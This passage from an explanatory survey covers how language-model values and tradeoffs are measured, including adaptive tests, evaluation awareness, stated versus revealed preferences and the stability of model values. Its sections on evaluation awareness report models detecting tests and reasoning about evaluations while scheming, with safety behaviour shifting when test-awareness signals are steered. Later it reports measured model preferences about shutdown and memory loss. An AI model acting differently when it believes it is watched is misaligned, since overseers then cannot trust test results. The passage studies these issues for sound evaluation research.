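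Six items are still few, and real models have quirks that would cause more false alarms. In the audit, person fit worked about as well with 100 items as with 196, but a typical adaptive test has far fewer. A tester can combine the extra items from several tests of the same model to get a more reliable result.

Giving every model the same easy and hard items is simplest and lets the tester compare individual answers between tests, but those items will leak sooner. An item that is hard for most models may be near the level of a very strict model, so the tester would need to spread the items widely or choose them using the current estimate of the model's level.

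### How well models recognise evaluations

In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models judged whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. The collection has 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random evaluation transcript a higher "evaluation" score than a random transcript from real use. Guessing would give 0.5. In each closed-source family, the newest model did best, so later models are probably better still.

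An AUROC of 0.89 measures how well a model distinguishes test transcripts from transcripts of real use, not the share of tests it notices. The models read transcripts and answered direct questions about them, so Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. This bound depends on models answering such questions honestly. The transcripts of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a provider's ordinary traffic.

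Models' internal activations provide similar evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models. For every model, the classifier separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. The activations therefore contain information about whether a prompt is an evaluation, but this alone does not show that the model uses that information when it answers.

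Models sometimes say, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of the runs where it was scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates depend heavily on the tests. Models that do not reason before answering mention evaluations less than 1 percent of the time, though they may still recognise when they are being evaluated.

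The effect on behaviour is harder to measure, because tests that look realistic usually differ from obvious ones in other ways too. The best evidence that Li and colleagues cite comes from experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed a model's internal signals of being tested. This changed the model's behaviour on safety tests, so recognising a test can change how a model behaves. But the effect on a value tradeoff could be quite different in size, and its direction is uncertain. A model might behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it concludes that nothing in the scenario is real.

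### Runs of similar dilemmas

A single question about a friend's bad cake could easily come from a user, but twenty versions that differ only in the stakes look like an experiment. Adaptive selection may make them look even more like one, because the items become more alike as the test approaches the model's indifference point.

If the model sees all the items in one conversation, weak clues that it is being tested can add up. Suppose it starts with a 1 percent probability that it is in a test, and each dilemma is 1.5 times as likely to appear in a test as in ordinary use. If the clues were independent, ten dilemmas would raise the probability to 37 percent. Similar dilemmas are not independent clues, but their repetition is also a clue, so the true figure could be lower or higher.

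Testers can use the method of Li and colleagues to check whether their own test becomes easier to recognize as it gets longer. They would show models transcripts containing one, five and twenty dilemmas, mixed with transcripts of real use, and see whether the AUROC rises with the number of dilemmas. *EvalDetectBench* found that questions that work well for one model can work badly for another, with differences of up to 0.08 in AUROC, so testers should choose them separately for each model. It also found that a transcript's style affects how much it looks like a test, whoever the judge is, so the transcripts of real use should come from models in the same family as the one being tested.

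Giving each item in a new conversation removes the repetition, at least for a model without memory between conversations. Each item still has to look natural by itself. If the items have to share a conversation, testers can mix in unrelated tasks, but this makes the test longer.

### Earlier answers in the same conversation

Keeping earlier answers in the conversation causes a separate problem, even if the model never detects that it is being tested. IRT multiplies the probabilities of the answers, which assumes that the answers are independent given θ. A model that can read its earlier answers might repeat them to stay consistent, or comply after refusing several times.

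Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers to each of 20 items, but has a 65 percent chance of repeating its previous answer. Successive answers then have a correlation of 0.3, and the 20 answers carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. The true standard error is about 36 percent larger than the reported one. A cumulative sum might flag the resulting runs of similar answers, but it could not show whether consistency or recognition of the test caused them.

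In an adaptive test, an early answer determines which items come next. This is a particular problem when the test estimates the price of a tradeoff. Each time the model declines to wait an hour, for example, the next offer is higher. A model that sees the whole sequence could conclude that refusing raises the offer and hold out for more money on its user's behalf. The test would then measure how the model bargains, and the estimated price would be too high.

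Starting a new conversation for each item also solves this problem, and it adds little overhead unless every item needs a long introduction. The adaptive program records earlier answers, so the model does not need to see them. When a scenario needs many turns, such as a long office task, the tester can treat the whole task as one item with several possible scores.

A tester who wants to keep the items together should first measure how much their order matters. The simplest experiment is to give a model the same item at the start of some conversations and after nine related items in others. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from 50 to 60 percent in how often the model gives the keyed answer, the tester needs about 390 answers in each position. Varying the nine earlier items would show whether the effect comes from the model's previous answers or only from the length of the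 conversation.

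## Whether the estimate predicts behaviour outside the test

Suppose a test avoids all of these distortions and gives a model a θ for honesty with a standard error of 0.2. The small error means the model's answers are consistent enough to place it precisely on the scale, but the scale may not measure honesty, and the model may still be dishonest when it reports on a failed software job. A questionnaire of 50 rewordings of "Do you value honesty?" would also get very consistent answers, because nearly every model would say yes to all of them.

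Precision is different from validity, which is whether a test measures the trait it is named after. Convergent validity means the scores agree with other tests of the same trait, as GETA's scores did with public safety leaderboards. Predictive validity means the scores predict what a model does outside the test, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

A test's scores can fit psychological theory without predicting behaviour outside the test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models psychological tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were related to each other much as theory predicts, but their correlations with behaviour on practical tasks were weak or negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score, yet its recommendation letters for women emphasised their warmth and generosity. Larger models tended to score better on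 the racism test than smaller ones from the same family but behave worse, so a developer who relied on these scores might well choose the wrong model.

Precision still matters, because noise hides real relationships. By a standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the behaviour measure)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities of the test and the behaviour measure are 0.9 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.40. A perfectly reliable test would raise it only to 0.42. Beyond a certain point, the tester learns more by observing more behaviour than by adding items to the test.

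### Predicting which questions a model gets wrong

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether propensities help predict results on benchmarks not designed to measure them. They trained a classifier, called an assessor, to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. One version used ratings of each question's demands on 18 capabilities. Another also used the question's propensity intervals, such as the range of risk aversion within which a model should still choose well.

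The study used 12 models and six existing benchmarks, including the LSAT and SAT admission tests. When the assessor trained on five benchmarks and predicted results on the sixth, the propensity ratings raised its AUROC by 0.019 on average. It rose for ten of the 12 models (p = 0.007). When the assessor trained on other questions from all six benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

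A gain of 0.019 means that the assessor correctly orders 19 more of every 1,000 pairs made up of one question the model gets right and one it gets wrong. If the assessor already ordered 700 correctly, the propensity ratings would remove about 6 percent of its 300 mistakes. The improvement is real but small. The p-value shows that the gain was consistent across models, not that it was large. It probably overstates that consistency, because the 12 models come from four families and there were only six benchmarks to hold out.

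The two results may differ because an assessor that has seen other questions from a benchmark can learn what makes models fail there without using propensities. It cannot do this on an unfamiliar benchmark, which is the more useful case in practice.

A smaller experiment used 360 questions about short passages, half of them unanswerable from the passage. Adding ratings for a model's readiness to make claims about things it doesn't know raised the average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on how the researchers had prompted the models. This is a small gain for a propensity that should matter a great deal on such questions.

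The ratings added in these experiments describe the questions, and the assessor does not seem to receive the model's own θ. The results therefore support using the rubrics to describe questions, but they don't show that a θ from one test predicts the same model's behaviour on another. In addition, the assessor predicts whether a model answers correctly rather than how it chooses between values.

### What models claim and what they choose

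Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. A principle that a model endorses in general terms is a stated preference, and its decision in a concrete scenario is a revealed one.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared three measures of altruism in 24 models. The models sorted 32 words, such as "generous" and "greedy", into self-interest and other-interest. They then rated 15 statements about their own altruism. Finally, they chose between a selfish and an altruistic option in 17 scenarios, three times each. In one scenario, they chose whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all.

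Every model associated good words with altruism, but the strength of a model's association did not reliably predict its choices (r = 0.22, 95 percent confidence interval −0.19 to 0.57). Self-ratings predicted choices slightly better (r = 0.36, −0.04 to 0.66). Both intervals include no relationship and a fairly strong one, so, as Andric acknowledges, the study does not show that self-ratings are useless.

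The headline finding is that models claimed 77.5 percent altruism but acted altruistically only 65.6 percent of the time. These figures are not really comparable, because the first is an average rating of 5.65 on a seven-point scale, converted to a percentage, and the second is a share of choices. A model that rates itself 5.65 has not predicted that it will pick the altruistic option 77.5 percent of the time. Andric recommends that future tests ask models to predict their own behaviour, which would be a fairer comparison. The choices were also single letters of advice to an imaginary friend, so they are only slightly closer to real behaviour than the questionnaire.

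The gap between stated and revealed preferences also depends on which answers the tester counts. *Mind the Gap* ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from abstract comparisons and once from 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B always had to choose a side, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers excluded those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Strong preferences therefore seem to carry over to dilemmas better than weak ones. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to zero or below, because few clear choices remained.

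Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, measured consistency without asking models to describe themselves. They wrote two prompts for each of about 115,000 controversies from Wikipedia. On sweatshops, for example, the model has to explain in one answer why it believes they harm workers overall, and in the other why it believes they are necessary and even beneficial. A language model then scored how far the two answers' positions agreed, from 0 (complete contradiction) to 100 (complete agreement). Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 69, GPT-4o scored 25, and a GLM model that had only been pretrained scored 7.

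Refusals do not seem to explain much of the variation, although Gupta and colleagues say they do. A pair scores 100 if the model refuses both prompts and 50 if it refuses one. In their data, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused both prompts in 15 percent of pairs and one prompt in 30 percent, but excluding those pairs would raise its average slightly, to about 71. Haiku's score is also closer to the maximum than it looks, because the judge gave an average of only 82 to pairs written to agree completely.

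A low score is harder to interpret, because a model that writes both essays may have no settled view about sweatshops, or may have one but treat the prompts as a writing exercise. The benchmark measures whether a model keeps to one position when a prompt assumes the opposite, which depends on how readily it follows instructions as well as on its values.

### Whether preferences affect anything else

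*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. The prompt included a promise that if the model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own fitted ranking. Three language models then compared 8,400 pairs of texts without seeing the promises.

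The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 percent of the comparisons (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6 percent), which is no better than chance. Texts written after an instruction to try hard won 76.8 percent, so the judges could recognise better work. The same fitted rankings had predicted held-out choices very accurately, but they did not predict the quality of the texts.

It may not be the right behaviour to predict, though. A translator can prefer one charity to another and still translate with equal care for both, and most users would want an assistant to do the same. The promised outcome also had some effect when it was plainly harmful, as texts written for harmful causes won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with texts written for no stated cause.

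Other results suggest that preferences predict related choices better than they predict effort. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. However, *Value Leakage* (2026) found that when an agentic task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive it.

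The most worrying result for tradeoffs comes from *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, which estimated the same weights from answers to standard preference tasks and from moves in strategic games. In the preference tasks, every model gave a high weight to the environment. The weights inferred from the games were substantially lower, both for the environment and for the other player's payoff. A game also involves guesses about what the other player will do, which might account for part of the difference. Still, a tester who used only preference tasks would have overestimated how much a model gives up for the environment in a game.

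### Do models have stable values to locate?

Some researchers think that models have stable values and that the remaining problem is to measure them well. Their evidence includes findings that fitted utilities are coherent and that θ follows deliberate changes in a model's prompt. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, the models also preferred growth over connection in all four advice forums, and the preference was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 cases. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) checked whether models changed their decisions in everyday dilemmas when the prompt named the values behind each option. Larger models and those with more alignment training were generally more consistent.

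Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, provide perhaps the best evidence on tradeoffs. Each of their problems offered two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on everything. They fitted the formula

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ βⱼdⱼ

where dⱼ is A's lead over B on attribute j and βⱼ is the weight the model gives that attribute. The ratio of two weights is a rate of exchange, for example between safety and efficacy. Weights fitted to 400 problems predicted choices on 100 new ones with 80.4 percent accuracy, across four model families and three subjects.

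When the models named the attribute that had mattered most, their answers matched the fitted weights only 61 percent of the time. This is another reason to infer a tradeoff from a model's choices instead of asking the model. But Freedman and Toni fitted the weights separately for drugs, policies and software, and the new problems had the same format as the old ones, so the 80.4 percent figure shows stability only within one setting.

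The case against stable values is based on how models respond when the setting changes. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, in five question formats. These included a choice between two outcomes, a direct question about their rate of exchange, and a game in which the model stops collecting points once the downside becomes too great. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too many unusable answers, leaving five for the main analysis.

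Hung then split the variation in how different models ranked the outcomes into a part common to all the formats (12.4 percent) and a part that depended on the format (87.6 percent). The format-dependent part is well above what chance would explain, since it was below 36.5 percent in 95 percent of simulations with no format effect.

A generalisability coefficient restates this result as a reliability, estimating how well the models' rankings would hold up if the tester replaced the formats with others of the same kind. The coefficient was 0.35 with five formats, and Hung calculates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. The same calculation gives about 0.10 for a single format. Repeating the questions many times in that format would raise the coefficient only to about 0.12, even though the standard error would shrink almost to zero.

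*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a similarly low coefficient, 0.25, for five models on four safety benchmarks with four scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model). The confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so this is weak evidence by itself. The coefficient was low mainly because the models ranked differently on different benchmarks. That may only mean that the benchmarks measure different traits, as they seemed to in the factor analysis described earlier.

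Published error bars usually leave out this kind of variation. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, states that its confidence intervals account for the choice of its 225 scenarios but not for the wording of the prompt. It cites an earlier study in which 15 of 25 benchmark tasks had at least one pair of paraphrased prompts that produced roughly opposite rankings of the models.

Models could still have stable values despite Hung's low coefficient. The coefficient measures differences between models, so a ranking that all models share doesn't raise it. It would be low even if every model firmly preferred to keep its memory. Models may also have less settled answers to questions about their own shutdown than to questions about honesty. Some variation is also sensible, since the choice between honesty and kindness should depend on what is at stake.

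The sceptics can answer that stakes do not explain why a choice changes with the order of the options or the language of the prompt. They can also use the steering experiments to support their own view. If a system prompt can move a model from one end of the extraversion scale to the other, the estimate may describe the prompt as much as the model. Similarly, in the EigenBench experiment, the persona explained far more of the variation in scores than the underlying model did.

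### Values as dispositions

Voudouris and colleagues offer a definition that resolves part of this dispute. A disposition is a stable feature of a system that determines what it would do under various conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if something hit it hard enough. To measure its fragility, one varies the force and records how the probability of breaking changes. For an AI system, they write this relationship as

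p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour, π stands for the relevant features of the situation and θ for the relevant properties of the system. For a propensity, the features in π are incentives, such as what the user wants, how the request is justified and whether anyone seems to be watching.

On this view, a model whose honesty varies with the stakes can still have a stable disposition, just as a glass that survives a light tap is still fragile. The whole curve relating honesty to stakes has to be stable. A single number describes the disposition well only if the tester has identified what the behaviour depends on. Voudouris and colleagues compare benchmark scores to measuring the temperature of tea by dipping in various objects and counting how many react. If five out of eight react, the tea is "62.5 percent" hot, but the number depends on which objects were available.

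They propose four steps. First, the tester specifies the system, since a model with a safety filter is a different system from the model alone. Second, the tester proposes which features of the situation influence the behaviour. Third, the tester defines a scale for each feature before testing. Fourth, the tester varies the features and records how often the behaviour occurs. Cedro and colleagues come close to this procedure in their price experiments, where they varied the payment.

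The definition does not specify which features belong in π. Stakes clearly belong, and the order of the options clearly should not matter. Language and persona are harder to classify, because a developer may want a model to behave differently as a children's tutor than as a legal assistant. The tester has to decide which changes in behaviour are part of the value and which are errors. Signs that the model is being evaluated are especially difficult, because nearly every test contains them and most real use does not.

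### Why a short adaptive test is vulnerable

If a model's tradeoff between two values depends on the situation, a short test returns a precise average over the situations it includes. Without content balancing, adaptive selection can make those situations less representative, because it favours items the model could answer either way. Suppose a model always chooses honesty with patients and tact with friends, but could choose either with colleagues. The test will tend to select items about colleagues, and its θ will describe the one setting in which the model has no consistent preference.

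The standard error from a test in one situation leaves out variation between situations. Suppose a model's price for an hour's wait varies between situations with a standard deviation of 0.8, on the earlier scale where each unit doubles the payment. A hundred well-placed offers in one situation give a standard error of 0.13. If that result is used to estimate the model's typical price across situations, the likely error is √(0.13² + 0.8²), or 0.81, about six times as large.

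Variation of this size is plausible. Hung cites a 2026 study by Trhlik and colleagues in which changing the deployment context changed models' exchange rates by a median factor of 2.47.

### Estimating the spread as well as the mean

A better design would choose situations at random and adapt only within each one. For the price of an hour's wait, it could work like this:

1. List the situations the result should cover, varying the user, the reason for the wait, the language and the model's role. Records of real use are a better source than the tester's imagination.
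2. Draw 20 situations at random.
3. In each one, make five offers adaptively and estimate the price.
4. Calculate the variance of the 20 estimates and subtract the part due to measurement error. The remainder, τ², is the true variance between situations.
5. Report the mean, its standard error and τ.

With a = 1.5, five well-placed offers give a standard error of about 0.61 in each situation. If the 20 estimates have a standard deviation of 1.0, then τ² = 1.0² − 0.61², so τ is about 0.79. The standard error of the mean is 1.0 / √20, or 0.22. Spreading the hundred questions over 20 situations therefore estimates the typical price almost four times as precisely as asking them all in one situation.

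The value of τ shows how much the price varies between situations. If the typical price is €12, the price in a new situation should usually fall between about €4 and €37. A developer who needs to know how the model will behave in one particular product would therefore do better to test that product directly than to rely on the €12 figure. With 20 situations, τ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0.

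The tester could ask about each situation in two wordings to separate sensible variation from noise. If the price differs between a doctor's appointment and a haircut but stays the same when either is rephrased, the model is responding to the situation. If rephrasing changes the price just as much, most of τ reflects the wording. This doubles the number of questions unless the tester cuts the number of situations from 20 to ten.

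The existing battery by Romero and colleagues has about 300 items for each propensity, spread over ten contexts. A tester could estimate θ separately in each context and see how much it varies. However, an average across these contexts would not represent everyday use, because they come from high-risk areas such as financial advice and cybersecurity.

The same design can test predictive validity. The tester sets aside a few situations in which the model has to act, such as a long office task where it books appointments and can accept a delay for a discount. The tester then uses the other situations to predict a price and a range, and checks whether the model's decisions fall within that range. A fair baseline is the average price of other models in the same task. If the model's own test results predict its decisions no better than this average, the test has not measured anything specific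 to that model, however small the estimate's standard error. No published study seems to have tried this with an adaptive test of a value tradeoff.
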